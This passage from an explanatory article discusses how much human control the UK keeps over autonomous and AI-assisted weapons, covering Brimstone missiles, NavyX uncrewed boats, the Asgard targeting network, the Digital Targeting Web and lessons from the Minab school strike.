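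The objection is that a radar match identifies only the type of vehicle, while the legality of an attack often depends on other facts. Several armies build ambulances on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier. The red cross painted on the side makes such a vehicle illegal to attack, but a radar that measures shape cannot detect it. The radar also cannot detect whether a tank's crew are trying to surrender, or whether rebels on the friendly side have recently captured the tank. A person watching through a camera might notice. The Ministry of Defence conceded the general point in *JDN 2/11* (2011), the doctrine note that contained the old British definition. It wrote that a school bus and a tank are "merely algorithms in a programme" to a robotic system, with no human judgement to appeal to during the attack.

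The crew's control depends heavily on what they know about the ground inside the limits they set. At Sebha, NATO had already found a concentration of armour, so setting a search area around it was a decision about those vehicles. Using the same settings on a road that nobody had watched since the day before would be closer to a guess, though the missile would work with them just the same. Flight time also matters. CSIS credits Brimstone 2, in service since 2016, with a range of more than 40 kilometres, which means about a minute and a half of flight at the speed in the example above. Setting limits in advance seems an adequate form of control for short flights over well-watched ground, but it gets weaker as flights get longer or the ground is watched less closely.

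### What people have called it

In 2007, before the word "autonomous" became controversial, the RAF's guide to its aircraft and weapons, which Marsh quotes, described Brimstone as "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". Four years later, JDN 2/11 was more cautious. It suggested that, with the help of data from Brimstone, drones could probably operate with some autonomy where targets were easy to tell apart, but not in crowded towns or coastal waters.

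Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, concluded that Brimstone crosses the threshold used by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He saw this as a problem for the campaign because states are much less willing to give up a weapon they already own than one that does not exist, and exempting such missiles from a ban would create a loophole. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016) responded to an open letter in which AI researchers had warned that such weapons were years away. It argued that the RAF already had one in Brimstone, though it said the missile was far less intelligent than a self-driving car.

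MBDA's two datasheets do not use the word "autonomous", and ministers have tended to name Brimstone when discussing money or deliveries to Ukraine. Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* reports that James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, was speaking about weapons in general when he said Britain had no "fully autonomous weapon systems". His statement is hard to reconcile with a paper Britain supported at the UN talks, because a Brimstone fired over a ridge meets the paper's description of an autonomous weapon. According to Article 36 (2023), the paper describes such a weapon as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator.

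The ministry could defend the missile more openly, since its 2022 policy allows humans to exercise control through limits set in advance. Watts urged the ministry to publish more about how people work with weapons that have "latent autonomous functions", a description that fits Brimstone well.

In October 2026 the ministry told Parliament that the latest version, Brimstone 3, was cleared for operations on Protector, the RAF's new remotely piloted drone, according to *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone* (Allison, 2026). Libertad Digital's *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (2026) reports that Typhoon fighters will have to wait until 2027 because the drone took priority. A Protector crew can circle for hours and hold a laser on one vehicle, so they should need the fire-and-forget mode less often than a fighter crew trying to evade anti-aircraft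 missiles.

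## Navy trial boats and the Army's Asgard targeting network

A Brimstone crew can set a sensible search area only if somebody has already found the enemy. Asgard, the Army's targeting network, helps find the enemy faster. Its software sorts reports from drones and soldiers, ranks the targets and suggests weapons, and a person approves the strike. The Royal Navy's trial boats are much further from use in combat, but they also raise the question of who commands a vessel with nobody aboard.

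### NavyX and its test ship

NavyX tests new equipment for the Royal Navy and tries to get what works to the fleet quickly. The Navy was using the name in November 2024, but it is unclear whether the unit still has it two years later.

NavyX has its own ship, XV Patrick Blackett (XV stands for "experimental vessel"), so it no longer has to ask for time on warships that the fleet needs elsewhere. The ship is 42 metres long and has a crew of five. The Royal Navy bought it as a Dutch crew and supply vessel and had it adapted and delivered within twelve months. Containers fasten to the deck, so one team can test a drone and the next can bring software meant to help a captain make decisions. Blackett, a naval officer who became a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, was the Admiralty's first director of operational research, which uses mathematics to help commanders choose between options.

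### A week in the Solent

In November 2024 NavyX spent a week testing an uncrewed Pacific 24 boat in the Solent, the busy strait off Portsmouth. The Pacific 24 is an inflatable-sided craft that sailors normally use for rescues, intercepting drug runners and getting ashore. NavyX had already tested the uncrewed version with NATO partners in Portugal, but never in British waters.

The Royal Navy (2024) described remote tests, in which a Royal Marine steered the boat from a console aboard Patrick Blackett, and autonomous tests, in which the boat followed manoeuvres and directions that the team had programmed beforehand. Commander Michael Hutchinson, Patrick Blackett's commanding officer, called the boat the first "fully autonomous" crewless boat to operate in UK waters. That description is generous, because the engineers on Taranis called this kind of operation automatic and used "autonomous"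 only for the part where the aircraft plotted its own route.

The boat also travelled through Portsmouth Harbour, around ferries, warships and private craft. The Navy's account does not make clear whether the Marine or the software was steering at the time. This matters because avoiding an unexpected ferry would test autonomy much better than following a set course.

The boat carried cameras and sensors. The Navy says it could add weapons, and that such a boat might one day scout, guard other ships or launch weapons itself. If a Marine at a console aimed and fired the weapons, the boat would be a remote-controlled weapon, not an autonomous one, under the Red Cross definition. But the console worked only at short range. NavyX hoped to extend the range by relaying the signal through a drone. Beyond that range, the Navy would have to decide, as with Taranis, whether the machine should need human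 permission to fire.

### Can a boat without a crew be a warship?

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a country's armed forces, carry that country's markings, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed boat can easily meet the first two conditions. The convention does not require the officer to be aboard, so a commander on another ship or ashore may be enough. The crew condition is harder to meet, unless lawyers are willing to count the people operating the boat remotely as its crew.

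Whether a boat is legally a warship matters little in peacetime, because other countries may not board a government vessel on official business either way. It matters more in war, because under the customary law of naval warfare only warships may attack the enemy or stop and search merchant ships. An armed boat that did not qualify as a warship would therefore have a doubtful right to fight.

The boat in the Solent mostly avoids the problem. Warships already carry boats of this kind, and its operator sat aboard a naval ship with an officer in command, so the Navy could treat it as part of that ship's equipment. This would not work for a large uncrewed vessel crossing an ocean alone. An office ashore might direct it for most of the voyage and a nearby frigate for the rest, and when the link failed it would follow its last instructions. The law requires an officer and a disciplined crew so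 that somebody is responsible for what a ship does, and the Navy would have to decide in advance who was responsible for such a vessel at each stage.

The ministry has not finished its rules for uncrewed vessels. In September 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that work "continues" with the Defence Maritime Regulator on how to regulate and classify them, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026). For now, all the Navy's autonomous craft operate under the Defence Maritime Regulations, which Pollard described as a health, safety and environmental framework. Such rules deal with risks like collisions and are probably adequate for an unarmed trial, but they do not settle who may order a boat to fire. Allison lists control and responsibility among the questions still open.

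Software that helps sailors decide what to attack may reach the fleet sooner than armed boats. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) lists Startle, a threat-assessment program for ships, among the Ministry of Defence's main projects for bringing AI into warfighting. The Army has shown much more of Asgard, its equivalent.

### How Asgard turns a sighting into a strike

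Asgard is a network, and the weapons attached to it can change. The Army calls it a recce-strike system, meaning that it joins reconnaissance sensors directly to weapons so that soldiers can quickly hit what they find. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025) pieces together how the first version worked from press reports and an account of its first exercise:

1. A sensor reports something. The sensor can be a drone, a radar or a soldier's own eyes.
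2. Software identifies the object, ranks it against other targets and suggests a weapon. In the exercise, a program called Altra, from the German company Helsing, identified the targets, and Lattice, from the American company Anduril, linked the network together. A third program, PRIISM, handled the legal review, the estimate of harm to civilians and the matching of weapon to target.
3. A person approves the strike.
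4. A weapon attacks. One of those in the exercise was the DART 250, a British jet-powered drone that flies up to 250 kilometres and destroys itself on impact.

Because a person gives approval at the third step, Asgard keeps a human in the loop and is not an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross sense. Public accounts do not make clear whether, at the second step, a lawyer reads each case in PRIISM or the program checks the target against stored rules. The person approving would need to know which. The maker of the DART 250 says its seeker can home in on jamming equipment, so even with human approval, the drone may select a target itself after launch, as Brimstone can.

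### From hours to minutes

The Army took Asgard to Estonia in May 2025 for Hedgehog, a NATO exercise, four months after the ministry awarded the contracts. Breaking Defense's *UK’s Project ASGARD plots next steps following live trials in Estonia* (2025) reports that 850 soldiers connected to the network through Samsung smartphones and that French and Estonian troops took part, but the exercise used only a limited range of equipment.

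The head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, said "What took hours, now takes minutes" in the Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*. At a briefing in London he spoke of "seconds or minutes", down from hours or even days. The ministry says that Asgard also made targeting more precise, but it has published no error rates. Outsiders do not know how often the software misidentified objects or how often operators rejected its proposals. The rejection rate would be especially useful because if operators never rejected a proposal, either the software was excellent or they were not really checking it.

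The ministry also hasn't shown which steps Asgard made faster. If the network saves time mainly by removing phone calls and the retyping of coordinates, the person who approves a strike could have as long to think as before, perhaps longer. The ministry credits Asgard with "significantly cutting decision-making time", which suggests that this person has less time, though it may be referring to the whole process.

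The i Paper, as quoted by Drone Wars UK, reported that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed. In 2026 Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain also needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). These two statements are hard to reconcile unless "always" means "normally".

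People close to Asgard also use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. They told Breaking Defense that a future version would find targets, choose weapons and cue helicopters or jets by itself. They described the commanders who would give final confirmation as "on-the-loop", although a commander is in the loop if the system has to wait for confirmation.

Asgard was still under development in late 2026. The Army had planned a second exercise in Estonia for that spring, using more AI. The next phase is meant to serve the headquarters of the Army's largest formations. Computer Weekly reports that companies including Oracle, BT and Faculty AI have won contracts under the purchasing arrangement that the ministry calls Asgard's "primary delivery route".

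### The Digital Targeting Web

Asgard is the Army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, a programme worth more than £1 billion to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. The Navy and the RAF are building their own parts. The ministry aimed to deliver the first elements in 2026 and a wider web in 2027. Pollard (2026), in *Military Intelligence*, described the initial work as the digitisation of selected targeting processes and gave no date for the complete system.

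General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired officer who helped write the 2025 defence review, described a more ambitious system to MPs in July 2026, according to Drone Wars UK. He said that AI manages the data from every satellite, ship, drone and phone, "supervised by clever people", and that the targeting web supports decisions that include ranking targets and allocating them to weapons.

It is hard to establish what people do in these systems. POST, Parliament's science office, gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a ship detects drones heading for an island base, and people at a headquarters confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby. A commander learns that the drone is available. Presumably someone also decides to fire, but POST does not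 mention this.

The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, published in March 2026 to tell companies what to build, requires humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that the machine decides and the human assists, which is the opposite of what "in the loop" normally means. The ministry probably meant that AI should do the augmenting, since the same page refers to "human decision-makers" and describes operators who validate the AI's outputs and ensure that they comply with the rules of engagement. Elsewhere in the book, decision-makers authorise courses of action.

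Still, a company could reasonably use that page to design either a product that shows an officer the evidence and waits for a decision, or one that presents a decision for the officer to validate. One of the book's guiding principles, "Assume automation; prove trust", favours the second, although it also requires explanations and records that nobody can alter, which would at least help investigators after a bad strike. The Ministry of Defence planned to revise the book every quarter, so it has had chances to fix the wording.

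The same month, the ministry's targeting office showed slides to companies at an industry day. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) for the think tank RUSI, quotes one of the office's principles as "automation by default, human by exception". A summary of a November 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gives the first word as "autonomous". Most steps in targeting are routine, such as moving data between systems or working out which drone is free, and automating these would be unobjectionable. But neither version distinguishes them from the decision to attack. If the principle covers that decision, it is difficult to reconcile with a human in the loop, because a person who steps in only by exception is on the loop at most.

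Article 36's criticism of the ministry's 2017 pledge applies here too. Keeping a human in the loop is a real limit only if the ministry specifies what that person must do.

### Should safeguards make targeting faster?

Another principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this is a misunderstanding of what safeguards are. A legal review is an extra step, which takes time even when a computer performs it. They compare the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Four companies, including Thales and Leonardo, paid for the research, so the objection does not come from people hostile to the defence industry.

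They are right if the comparison is with having no safeguards, but the principle makes some sense if the comparison is with the safeguards the armed forces use now. A program can check a building against the list of protected sites much faster than a staff officer with a spreadsheet, and without skipping lines through fatigue. But requiring every safeguard to speed things up is a problem, because some checks are slow only because somebody has to find out a fact that is not in any database, such as who has moved into the building since the last photograph. A team under that requirement will be tempted to keep the quick checks and drop these.

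Some of the practitioners whom the RUSI researchers interviewed doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical checks. Many argued that because Britain's enemies ignore the rules, slowing down to follow them is an unacceptable risk. Delay can be dangerous, since enemy guns that survive while a lawyer reviews the strike can kill British soldiers. But that is a stronger reason for having more lawyers, or faster ones, than for doing without them, because the laws of war bind Britain whatever its enemy does.

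Other officials see little to debate, and one senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. This is true of the written policy, which still rests on the ministry's traditional documents and NATO doctrine. Tollast and colleagues call this view premature because nobody has yet settled how the finished targeting web will work. They also describe a case that was hardly foreseen when the old rules were written, in which a drone checks a satellite detection and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit with no human involved.

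An Army officer quoted in Forces News' *New tech will help cut through the clutter* expects more data to make targeting cleaner. The RUSI researchers accept that more data could do this in theory, by making identification more reliable and improving estimates of civilian harm. But the Army could still make more mistakes if it struck more targets. For example, if software halved the error rate and the Army struck ten times as many targets, the number of errors would be five times as high.

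According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry has replaced its outside AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", and ministers have exempted a new £100 million taskforce for military AI from standard financial and procedural controls. The new group's name no longer mentions ethics, though the group may be as critical as the old panel. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that the new government had strengthened its commitment to the country's military AI ambitions in the preceding weeks.

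### Approval at 3,000 targets a day

Walker wants a single British brigade to be able to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger force that could present thousands of possible targets. RUSI reports that one European general would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds.

Human judgement is possible at that rate. If an officer spent ten minutes on each target, 3,000 would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 officers on twelve-hour shifts. An army could find 42 officers, but it might not want to. *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for air power, calls for more than ten times the targeting capacity "without expanding the human workforce". That would leave officers less than one minute per target, unless software freed the staff from much of their other work.

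One minute may be long enough to decide whether to strike a tank in an empty field with a drone overhead, but not a radio signal that might be a headquarters or a decoy, and might come from a block of flats. Tollast and colleagues point out that signals alone will often not justify a strike, so commanders will need a second sensor, and every other unit will want the same one. They also expect junior commanders to take most of these decisions, because ministers and generals, who are used to overseeing single strikes, could not follow hundreds a day.

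The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how human approval can fail. It killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military compound, but it had been walled off for at least nine years, and satellite images showed its painted walls and sports facilities. Drone Wars UK, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, a job that had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. Some staff expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag out-of-date information, and some relied too much on its AI.

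The Pentagon had not published its findings when Drone Wars UK wrote, and Maven is a different system from Asgard. The software was also not the only change, because the Pentagon had cut the offices that work to protect civilians. But people approved the targets, and anyone with a few minutes and a recent photograph would probably have noticed a playground. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. The Digital Targeting Web's designers seem to want this sort of fast, automatic safeguard, and it might well have saved the school if someone had had time to read the warning.
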